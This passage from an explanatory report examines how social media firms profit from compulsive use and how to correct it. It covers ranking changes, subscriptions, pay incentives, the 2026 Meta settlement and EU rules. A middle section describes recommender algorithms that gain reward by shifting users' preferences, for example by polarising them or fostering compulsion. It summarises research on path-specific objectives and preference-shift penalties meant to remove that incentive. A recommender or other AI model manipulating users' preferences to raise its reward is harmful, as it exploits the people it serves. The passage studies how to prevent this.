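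A new ranking may do little for general well-being. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group kept off it for six months, and found no difference in well-being. Workshop participants agreed that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, but that specific experiences are easier to improve. One platform found it much easier to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers than to make teenagers happier. YouTube also chose a narrow target, reducing "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

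### Why a chronological feed is a weak remedy

Legislators often propose a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, because it is simple and removes the engagement formula, but it is expensive. In the 2020 experiments, a mostly chronological feed reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. If the number of ads per minute and the price per ad stayed the same, advertising revenue from those users would fall by the same percentages. In a long-running Twitter experiment, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

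Users sometimes saw more untrustworthy or abusive content in a chronological feed. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of mildly abusive posts was about 8% higher. These companies' engagement-based feeds also use quality signals, which a firm loses if it drops the whole formula. A chronological feed also favors frequent posters, because an account that posts every hour takes up 24 times as much space as a friend who posts once a day.

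A chronological feed may still suit some people. An audit of Twitter found less anger in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one, and some of the time people save by using it may be time they didn't want to spend. But few people choose it; between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

The Meta settlement requires a chronological option, but users have to switch it on. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that this was a missed opportunity, because few people change default settings. She would have preferred a feed that users could build from topics and people they chose.

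### Removing the reward for changing the user

Changing the ranking formula alters which posts score highly, but an algorithm that plans ahead may still gain from changing what its users want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that gain during training. They first identify the "delicate" part of the system's environment, such as a user's political beliefs. A part is delicate if designers can't easily write down what it should be and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

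For a recommender whose delicate state is the user's tastes, training would work as follows:

1. Draw the causal diagram and mark every path from the recommendations to the reward that runs through the user's tastes.
2. Choose a default way of recommending, such as a simple method that the designers trust.
3. Forecast how the user's tastes would develop under that default.
4. For each possible recommendation, estimate the reward it would earn if the user's tastes followed the forecast, whatever the system actually recommended.
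5. Train the system to maximise this estimate.

If a is the recommendation, the objective is:

score(a) = expected reward from a, with tastes as they would be under the default

This is closely related to Pearl's natural direct effect. In the earlier example of a feature that raised use to 56 minutes a day, a path-specific objective would give the system credit for 52 minutes but not for the other four, which depended on added compulsion.

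A path-specific objective would also remove the reward for polarising users in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. In the example based on that simulation, showing seven right-wing posts lost about 2.1 clicks at first but gained about 5.3 later. With this objective, the system would score the later posts as if the user's tastes had not changed, so the gain would disappear and the strategy would lose about 2.1 clicks overall.

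The system can still respond to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, but it takes the short one if the person has fallen into the river for some other reason. Similarly, a recommender could adapt to a user who had become interested in politics independently. The example also shows a limit of the method, which removes a motive for causing harm but doesn't add one for preventing it.

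The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to damage it. This may often be false for recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues trained one in a simulation with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. If the videos that people most enjoy are also the ones that form a habit, a recommender could make people compulsive just by serving their current tastes well.

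In practice, the firm also has to at least partly observe tastes or cravings, decide which are delicate, and estimate what would have happened to them under the default. Experiments generally cannot show this when effects unfold over several steps, for the same reason that an A/B test could not show the 52 minutes. The firm must instead rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

A firm can remove the incentive from the algorithm during training and still bring it back when managers choose which version to launch. If they compare the path-specific version with an ordinary one in an A/B test and launch whichever gets more clicks, they may choose the version that changes its users.

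### Penalising changes in what users want

A firm can instead penalise the change itself, whether or not the system had any incentive to cause it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would have the firm predict these changes before launch:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, so that it learns how their preferences develop.
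2. Use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.
3. Define some "safe shifts" for comparison. One option is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if recommendations were random, which Carroll and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for natural development.
4. Train the recommender to choose items that would appeal to users under their actual preferences and under both of the safe alternatives.

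The training objective adds three values with equal weight:

score = value under current preferences + value under starting preferences + value under natural preferences

Suppose a recommender turns a casual viewer into someone who watches only conspiracy videos. The first value may be high, because the viewer now likes these videos. The other two will be low, because the viewer would not have wanted them when first opening the app, and would probably not have come to want them if the recommendations had been random.

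Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences could move towards positions where their choices were easier to predict. The results below are average totals over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Under starting preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
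| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by leading users to preferences they had not started with. Judged by their starting preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this a slight expense, but few firms would consider a 30% loss slight. Compared with the recommender that maximised only immediate engagement, the loss was about 8%, so a firm that was not already optimising for the long term would lose much less engagement by adopting the penalty.

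These figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences worked. In a more realistic version, the recommender was trained on a model learned from past records. The penalty then reduced engagement by 14% but still kept the recommendations valuable as judged by users' starting preferences.

The method may also penalise changes that people welcome. Someone who discovers a love of chess through recommendations has moved away from their starting preferences, and might never have found chess in a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their safe shifts are incomplete and will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. The model also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and a compulsive user's choices may reveal little about what they want.

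Carroll et al. and Farquhar et al. report simulations, not trials on a live platform. The simulations show that the methods can work when users behave as the researchers assumed, but not what either method would cost a real firm.

Both methods avoid defining what is good for users. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue for training systems to maximise welfare directly, which means deciding how much each person's gain or loss counts. Suppose a change raises welfare by 0.03 for each of 98% of users and lowers it by 1 for each of the vulnerable 2%. Average welfare rises by about 0.009 if everyone counts equally, but falls if the losses count double. A firm that trains on a simple average has therefore chosen to give vulnerable users no extra protection.

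### Subscriptions, pay and targets

A firm can weaken the incentive by earning money differently. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the most promising experiments with feeds are on platforms that do not rely on ordinary advertising, such as LinkedIn, a professional network, and Hinge, a dating app that advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Both carry ads but also charge some users, who presumably pay because they expect a better job or a relationship.

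But subscriptions don't always align a firm's interests with its users'. Suppose a dating app charges $30 a month. A member who finds a partner after three months pays $90, while one who takes nine pays $270. The app earns more from the faster match only if it attracts more than two extra members who each pay $90. A companion app has a similar problem, since an emotionally dependent subscriber may be slow to cancel.

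The effect also depends on the harm. A service with no ads cannot earn money from scam advertisers, and it gains less from each extra minute of compulsive scrolling. But users may be worse off overall, since paying a fee bothers them much more than seeing ads does. A large network would also lose members who could not afford the fee and become less useful to everyone else.

A firm can change what it rewards its staff for without changing its revenue. Where promotions and bonuses depend on engagement, it could tie part of them to reducing a measured harm instead. Suppose a manager earns a $10,000 bonus for raising time spent by 1%, and autoplay would achieve this but make thousands of people lose sleep. The manager has a financial reason not to use autoplay only if the lost sleep would reduce the bonus by at least $10,000.

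The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives no example of a firm that ties staff pay to reducing harm, so the case for doing so rests on reasoning about incentives. If a firm paid bonuses for a drop in user reports, a team could earn them by hiding the report button, so someone outside the team should measure the harm. The firm should also delay part of the bonus for a year or more, because a change like Facebook's reduction in notifications looks like a failure at first.

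Meta's 0.15% limit capped the revenue that could be lost, but a firm can also set a minimum amount of harm to remove. In the earlier video app example, a $500,000 cap on lost revenue ruled out switching off autoplay at night, which would have kept 60,000 people from regularly losing sleep. If managers instead required the team to protect at least 50,000 people from that harm, the team would choose the autoplay change because it was the cheapest single change that met the target, and would have a reason to look for a cheaper way to meet it.

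A minimum can be wasteful if managers set it too high. Requiring the team to spare 100,000 people with one change would force it to block all videos after midnight, at a cost of $30 million. The firm could avoid this by also setting a maximum cost per person spared, such as $50, and adopting every fix below it. It should also decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods, but such a target is not a true minimum if a limit on lost revenue can override it.

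### What happens when growth slows

A firm can reverse any of these corrections, and it has the strongest reason to do so when it stops gaining users. If ad prices and ad load stay the same, a fix that cuts time per user by 2% leaves advertising revenue 2% lower than it would otherwise be. Revenue still grows by 7.8% in a year when the number of users grows by 10%, but it falls by about 1% when the number of users grows by only 1%.

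| Correction | How the firm could undo it | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or default | Make the limit easier to dismiss, or switch the feature back on | Anyone who uses the product |
| Survey or quality signal | Reduce its weight in the ranking formula | Published weights |
| Path-specific objective or penalty | Leave it out when training the next version | An auditor who can see the training records |
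| Subscription | Add a cheaper version with ads | Anyone who uses the product |
| Pay tied to harm | Change the bonus rules for the next year | Published measures of team performance |
| Minimum reduction in harm | Lower the target or redefine the harm | An independent survey that keeps the same questions |

Users are unlikely to notice changes to a ranking weight, a training penalty or a bonus rule. Moehring and colleagues would therefore require platforms to publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the measures they use to judge product teams. A firm could still reverse a change, but it would have to explain why.

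A firm can reasonably reverse a fix that doesn't work or that removes something users value. OpenAI may have had one of these reasons for letting ChatGPT become friendlier again in October 2025, or it may have been responding to competition. Keeping a holdout group of users on the less friendly version for a year could have shown whether the change brought the harm back.

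## What makes a firm correct a harm it profits from?

A firm has a financial reason to correct a profitable harm when keeping it would probably cost more than it earns. If the only cost is a legal penalty, the firm gains by correcting the harm when:

chance of paying × size of penalty > profit from the harm

Suppose a harm earns a firm $1 billion a year for ten years, after which the firm will pay either $17 billion or nothing. Correcting the harm is more profitable only if the chance of paying is above 59%. If the firm can pay in ten yearly instalments and discounts future money by 5% a year, the $17 billion is worth about $13.8 billion when the payments start, so the chance of paying must be above 73%.

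The penalty in this example is about the size of Meta's largest settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay American states up to about $17 billion over ten years. The states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied the claims and admitted no wrongdoing.

The payments of $1.7 billion a year equal 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) called them a 1% tax. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), a statement by the digital rights campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, puts one year's payment at about ten days of Meta's profit. That is consistent with Jackson's estimate that the whole sum equals about three months' profit.

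These comparisons show that Meta can afford the payments, but not whether the harm was still profitable after them. That depends on how much profit came from the harm, which isn't public. If compulsive use by young Americans had supplied 0.5% of Meta's revenue, or about $1 billion a year, payments of $1.7 billion a year would more than cancel a decade of gains. If it had supplied 2%, or $4 billion a year, Meta would still keep more than half of those gains.

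Meta also had to weigh the settlement against the risk of losing at trial. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) notes that Meta had warned of liability of up to $1.4 trillion. A court might never have awarded close to that much, but even a 1.2% chance of a $1.4 trillion penalty would have made $17 billion a reasonable price. Money may not have been Meta's only concern. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, told Jackson that Meta also risked the release of more damaging evidence and testimony from Zuckerberg.

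A penalty for past harm doesn't by itself give a firm a reason to stop. Meta owes the guaranteed part of the settlement money whether its teenage users sleep better or worse over the next ten years. Its legal reasons to change are the settlement's product terms, which courts can enforce, and the lawsuits the settlement did not end.

### Verdicts, settlements and trials to come

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about harm to young people. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason (2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce such harm, Tech Policy Press reported. The two sums total $942 million. The judge also ordered some design changes like those in Meta's later settlement with other states.

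A Los Angeles jury awarded KGM $6 million, about 16 minutes of Meta's revenue. The judge denied a new trial, and Meta appealed. A single award of that size would not change a large firm's behaviour, but thousands of individuals and school districts have filed similar suits. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion.

In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal test case brought by a school district. The defendants had chosen it from hundreds of cases to go first, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies. The next, brought by the Tucson Unified School District in Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027. A settlement can make a firm change its product, but it leaves open whether the plaintiffs could have proved that the product harmed them.

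The size of a penalty is also hard to predict. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) reports that New Mexico won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate privacy case over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data reached outside companies without the users' consent. As part of the August settlement, 48 states resolved claims over the same scandal for a combined $459 million. A firm that had used the $459 million figure to estimate its risk in New Mexico would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 50.

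Florida refused the August settlement and was still suing Meta in November. Its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

### What Meta agreed to

News reports valued the settlement at either $17 billion or $18 billion because Texas made a separate deal. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas gets a little over $1 billion more. Meta included Texas when it announced a total of about $18 billion.

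PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, added up the payment schedules in the main agreement. The guaranteed instalments come to $11.7 billion, and a further $5.0 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. Another $0.5 billion covers privacy claims and the states' legal costs. At a discount rate of 5%, everything except the $5.0 billion costs Meta about $10 billion in today's money, which is about the size of the charge Meta told investors to expect.

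For users under 18, the main product terms are:

- Facebook and Instagram together allow two hours of use a day, counted across all the accounts that Meta can link to the same teenager. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
- Both apps are unavailable from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging and settings.
- Meta mutes most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days.
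- Prompts encourage teenagers to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day.
- Like counts are hidden, and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery are banned.
- Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order.

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block, or change the default setting for like counts. These terms should therefore affect use more than the TikTok prompt that teenagers could dismiss, which cut their use by 1.4%. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent switches it off. Meta's announcement and PPC Land's reading of the agreement both describe switching it off as optional, although a civil-liberties lawyer quoted by Jackson described autoplay as off by default.

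An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. JURIST reports that the states will receive the auditor's findings and the public will get summaries. This partly addresses the worry that the audit reports would stay confidential, but how much depends on the detail in the summaries. The auditor has no right to legally privileged material, and Meta has claimed privilege before, when it tried to withhold its researchers' messages about legal advice.

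The agreement also requires Meta to collect some evidence on whether the terms work. Meta must give the auditor data on how teenagers respond to the pause prompts, with separate figures for those who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. If it wants courts to presume it has complied, it must also assess the prompts and either improve them or explain why not. These data would show whether the prompts reduce use, but Meta could meet the requirement without measuring whether anyone felt or slept better.

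The judge approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pause prompts and the optional feed, and some other changes are due in 2027. It is therefore too early to measure the settlement's effect on teenagers.

### Why the settlement depends on Meta's rivals

Some of the terms become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules:

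| | If rivals don't follow | If rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limit and block last | Five years | Ten years |
| Most that Meta pays under the main agreement | $12.2 billion | $17.2 billion |

Meta's extra payment also depends on the rivals. In general, each rival that makes more than $10 billion a year in profit must owe the states at least as much. Meta named only YouTube and TikTok when it described this condition to investors. If the condition is never met, Meta keeps the $5.0 billion.

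Meta justifies the clause by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Participants in the experiment that hid toxic posts similarly replaced most of the time they lost with time on other sites. Economic models of competing platforms also suggest that a firm will accept a restriction more readily if its rivals must accept it too.

To see why a rival might refuse, suppose that it and Meta each earn $10 a month from a teenager who uses both apps. If only one company limits use, it loses $4, and $3 of that goes to the other. If both limit use, each earns $8.

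| | Rival has no limit | Rival has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has no limit | Meta $10, rival $10 | Meta $13, rival $6 |
| Meta has a limit | Meta $6, rival $13 | Meta $8, rival $8 |

Once a court has made Meta limit use, Meta gains $2 per teenager if its rival does the same, but the rival loses $5. The rival will therefore agree only if it expects to lose more than that in lawsuits. In this example the two firms earn most when neither has a limit, so they have no shared financial reason to protect teenagers unless the law creates one. Platformer calls the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison fits only in part, because in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would gain by cooperating, even though each does better by refusing.

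The clause gives the states a reason to apply that pressure, because they collect the last $5.0 billion only if Meta's competitors accept similar rules, whether through settlements, new laws or voluntary changes that an auditor has verified. Keller calls this a bounty a company pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says Google and TikTok can pay about $5.3 billion now or face lawsuits later (AEI).

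TikTok has followed Meta in one state, settling with Alabama in September 2026 just before a trial. According to *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026), teenagers in Alabama will get a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., pause prompts and an optional non-personalised feed. Keller puts the initial payment at $116.2 million, with another $183.8 million to come if enough other states settle with TikTok. Some of the wording matches Meta's agreement exactly, but Keller finds TikTok's product commitments weaker overall than Meta's.

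This does not trigger the stricter terms, even in Alabama, because YouTube and Snap would also have to accept equivalent rules and TikTok's limit is two hours instead of one. TikTok's deal might even weaken Meta's. According to Bansal and Hendrix, a state that gives another company better terms for comparable claims must adjust its agreement with Meta to match.

A new competitor could also undo the stricter terms if it reached 5 million American teenagers who averaged at least 30 minutes a day for four months and did not accept the rules. Games and AI chatbots are exempt from this provision. If teenagers who had used up their two hours switched to a companion app, the industry's adoption would still count as complete under the settlement, even though some of the compulsive use had only moved to another app.

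### Do the terms reach the ranking objective?

The settlement does not require Meta to change its ranking formula, so for teenagers who keep the personalised feed, Meta can still rank posts by how likely they are to hold attention, up to the daily limit. Endless scrolling also remains. The Center for Digital Democracy argues that the settlement covers the features of Meta's products "but not the engine that drives them", because Meta still sells young people's attention to advertisers.

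EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) similarly objects that the non-personalised feed, the provision with the most potential to reduce compulsive use, is only an option, and that Meta can keep using data on teenagers' behaviour to hold their attention. Many other terms overlap with protections that Meta already claimed to offer. Meta will at least have to remind teenagers of the optional feed every 90 days, in neutral wording.

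A daily time limit can still weaken Meta's incentive to rank posts in ways that make the feed more compulsive. Suppose one teenager would use Instagram for 60 minutes a day and another for 180. A more compulsive feed raises both figures by 10%, which adds 24 minutes in total. With a two-hour limit, the second teenager can't go over 120 minutes, so the more compulsive feed adds only the first teenager's 6 minutes, a quarter of what it would add without the limit.

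Under the Alabama limit, Meta can no longer gain extra minutes from the heaviest users, who are probably the most likely to have a problem. But it still has the same incentive to turn a one-hour user into a two-hour user. Teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes a day in TikTok's own test, and the limit would never stop a teenager who used the app for exactly that long each day. Meta also chooses its ranking for adults and teenagers together unless it decides otherwise, so a more compulsive feed could still win an A/B test if adults supply most of the gain.

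The night block comes closer to removing a particular harm. It prevents scrolling after midnight, and Meta gives up the advertising from those hours. But it also blocks late-night use that would do teenagers no harm, so it is still not a clean removal test.

The state attorneys general present the settlement as much better than what they could otherwise have secured. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) emphasises that Meta must make the changes within months. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) describes the terms as more comprehensive than any a court had previously ordered. Winning at trial and on appeal might have taken years, and the states could have lost.

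Meta calls the terms a new industry standard that builds on the teenage accounts it introduced in 2024. It had made some changes before the trial, so lawsuits aren't the only thing that has led it to act. But the trial had already begun when Meta accepted a time limit that teenagers can't dismiss. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for 15 years before criticising it publicly, told Bansal and Hendrix that she agrees with Meta about the need for an industry-wide standard, but asked "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there."

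Béjar says the settlement addresses serious problems without solving them, and wants Meta judged on its results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also says the settlement's success should depend on whether harm falls.

Linking the annual payment to results would go further. Suppose the payment fell by $100 million for each percentage point drop in the share of teenagers reporting unwanted sexual advances. If Instagram cut that share from 13% to 8%, Meta would save $500 million a year. Meta would then have a reason to look for the most effective fix, but also a strong reason to influence the survey, so someone independent would have to run it.

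### Free speech and age checks

Some critics think the settlement does too much. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including what people may read. Kosseff argues that the states used the threat of an enormous loss to obtain restrictions they could not have imposed by law. Lawyers call this kind of pressure on a company "jawboning".

Kosseff's clearest example is the rule on like counts. In 2025, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a similar rule in a California law because the state had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. He also objects to terms that require Meta to show teenagers less content about subjects such as gambling, "risky stunts", drug use and eating disorders. A filter strict enough to catch harmful posts about eating disorders could also hide advice on recovery.

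The states can reply that Meta agreed to the terms, and the settlement includes a statement that nobody signed it under duress. But Meta's consent doesn't show that the terms are fair to teenagers and other users, who had no part in the negotiations. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Jackson that it was unclear whether users had any legal way to challenge the terms. Keller similarly complains that private settlements give the public no real opportunity to object.

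These objections apply more strongly to the content rules than to a rule on notifications. A teenager who gets no notifications at 2 a.m. can still read the same posts in the morning, but one whose feed omits a subject may never learn that posts about it exist.

The First Amendment may also help explain why the settlement does not change the ranking. Meta (2025) had sued California over a law that restricts personalised feeds, arguing that the restrictions violated the First Amendment. According to Kosseff, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the Constitution protects platforms' choices about what their feeds contain. A law that dictated ranking weights would therefore face a serious challenge. The remedies that address the incentive most directly may thus be the hardest for an American state to impose.

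The time limits and other protections also require Meta to know who is under 18. To find out, it must estimate or check adults' ages too, which can make it harder to use the apps anonymously. Ruane expects this to increase Meta's surveillance of all its users. The agreement restricts how Meta may use the data and how long it may keep them, but users have to trust the company to comply.

The checks will also make mistakes. If Meta uses outside age-checking tools, then within a year they must misclassify as adults no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17 and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Out of a million 16- and 17-year-olds, up to 100,000 could therefore lose every protection. Meta could reduce that number by treating more doubtful cases as teenagers, but then more adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's account.

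The Center for Digital Democracy worries instead that Meta runs the systems that decide who counts as a child and has a commercial interest in the result. If a teenager passes as an adult, Meta can sell advertising against unlimited use. Annual outside testing reduces this risk for the tools themselves, but critics also want independent experts to examine how Meta uses them.

### Europe's duty to assess risks

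The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to children and to mental health. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

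The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, has begun to apply it to compulsive use. According to PPC Land, the Commission listed endless scrolling, autoplay and push notifications among the features of concern in its preliminary findings on addictive design, issued on 10 July 2026. The American settlement leaves endless scrolling in place and makes autoplay optional. In April, the Commission had also provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram failed to keep out children under 13.

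Both sets of findings are preliminary. A company can examine the Commission's evidence, reply to it and offer changes before the Commission decides whether there has been a breach. If it finds one, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta that would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue, or seven times what it will pay the American states in an average year. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, or about $28 million a day for Meta, until the company complies. Daily penalties give a firm a direct reason to stop, because the total rises for as long as the breach continues.

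Liability usually comes long after the harm begins. The American states began investigating social media companies in 2021, sued Meta in 2023 and went to trial in 2026, and Meta will pay the last instalment in 2035. A firm that earned $1 billion a year from a harm would have made about $5 billion between the start of the investigation and the first payment.

The two approaches also affect whether a firm looks for harm. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid research that plaintiffs could use, as the messages from Meta's researchers about legal advice suggest. Under the European rules, failing to assess a serious risk is itself a breach, so ignorance is a weaker defence. Regulators also don't have to prove that a product injured a particular person, the point on which YouTube's lawyer challenged KGM's case.

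But a company writes its own risk assessment and can define a harm narrowly, much as Béjar fears Meta will do in the United States. It also pays its auditor. Access to data lets outside researchers check some of the company's claims, but those who receive only viewing records can't tell which viewing people regretted. Lawsuits have an advantage because plaintiffs can question a company's managers under oath and force it to hand over internal messages.
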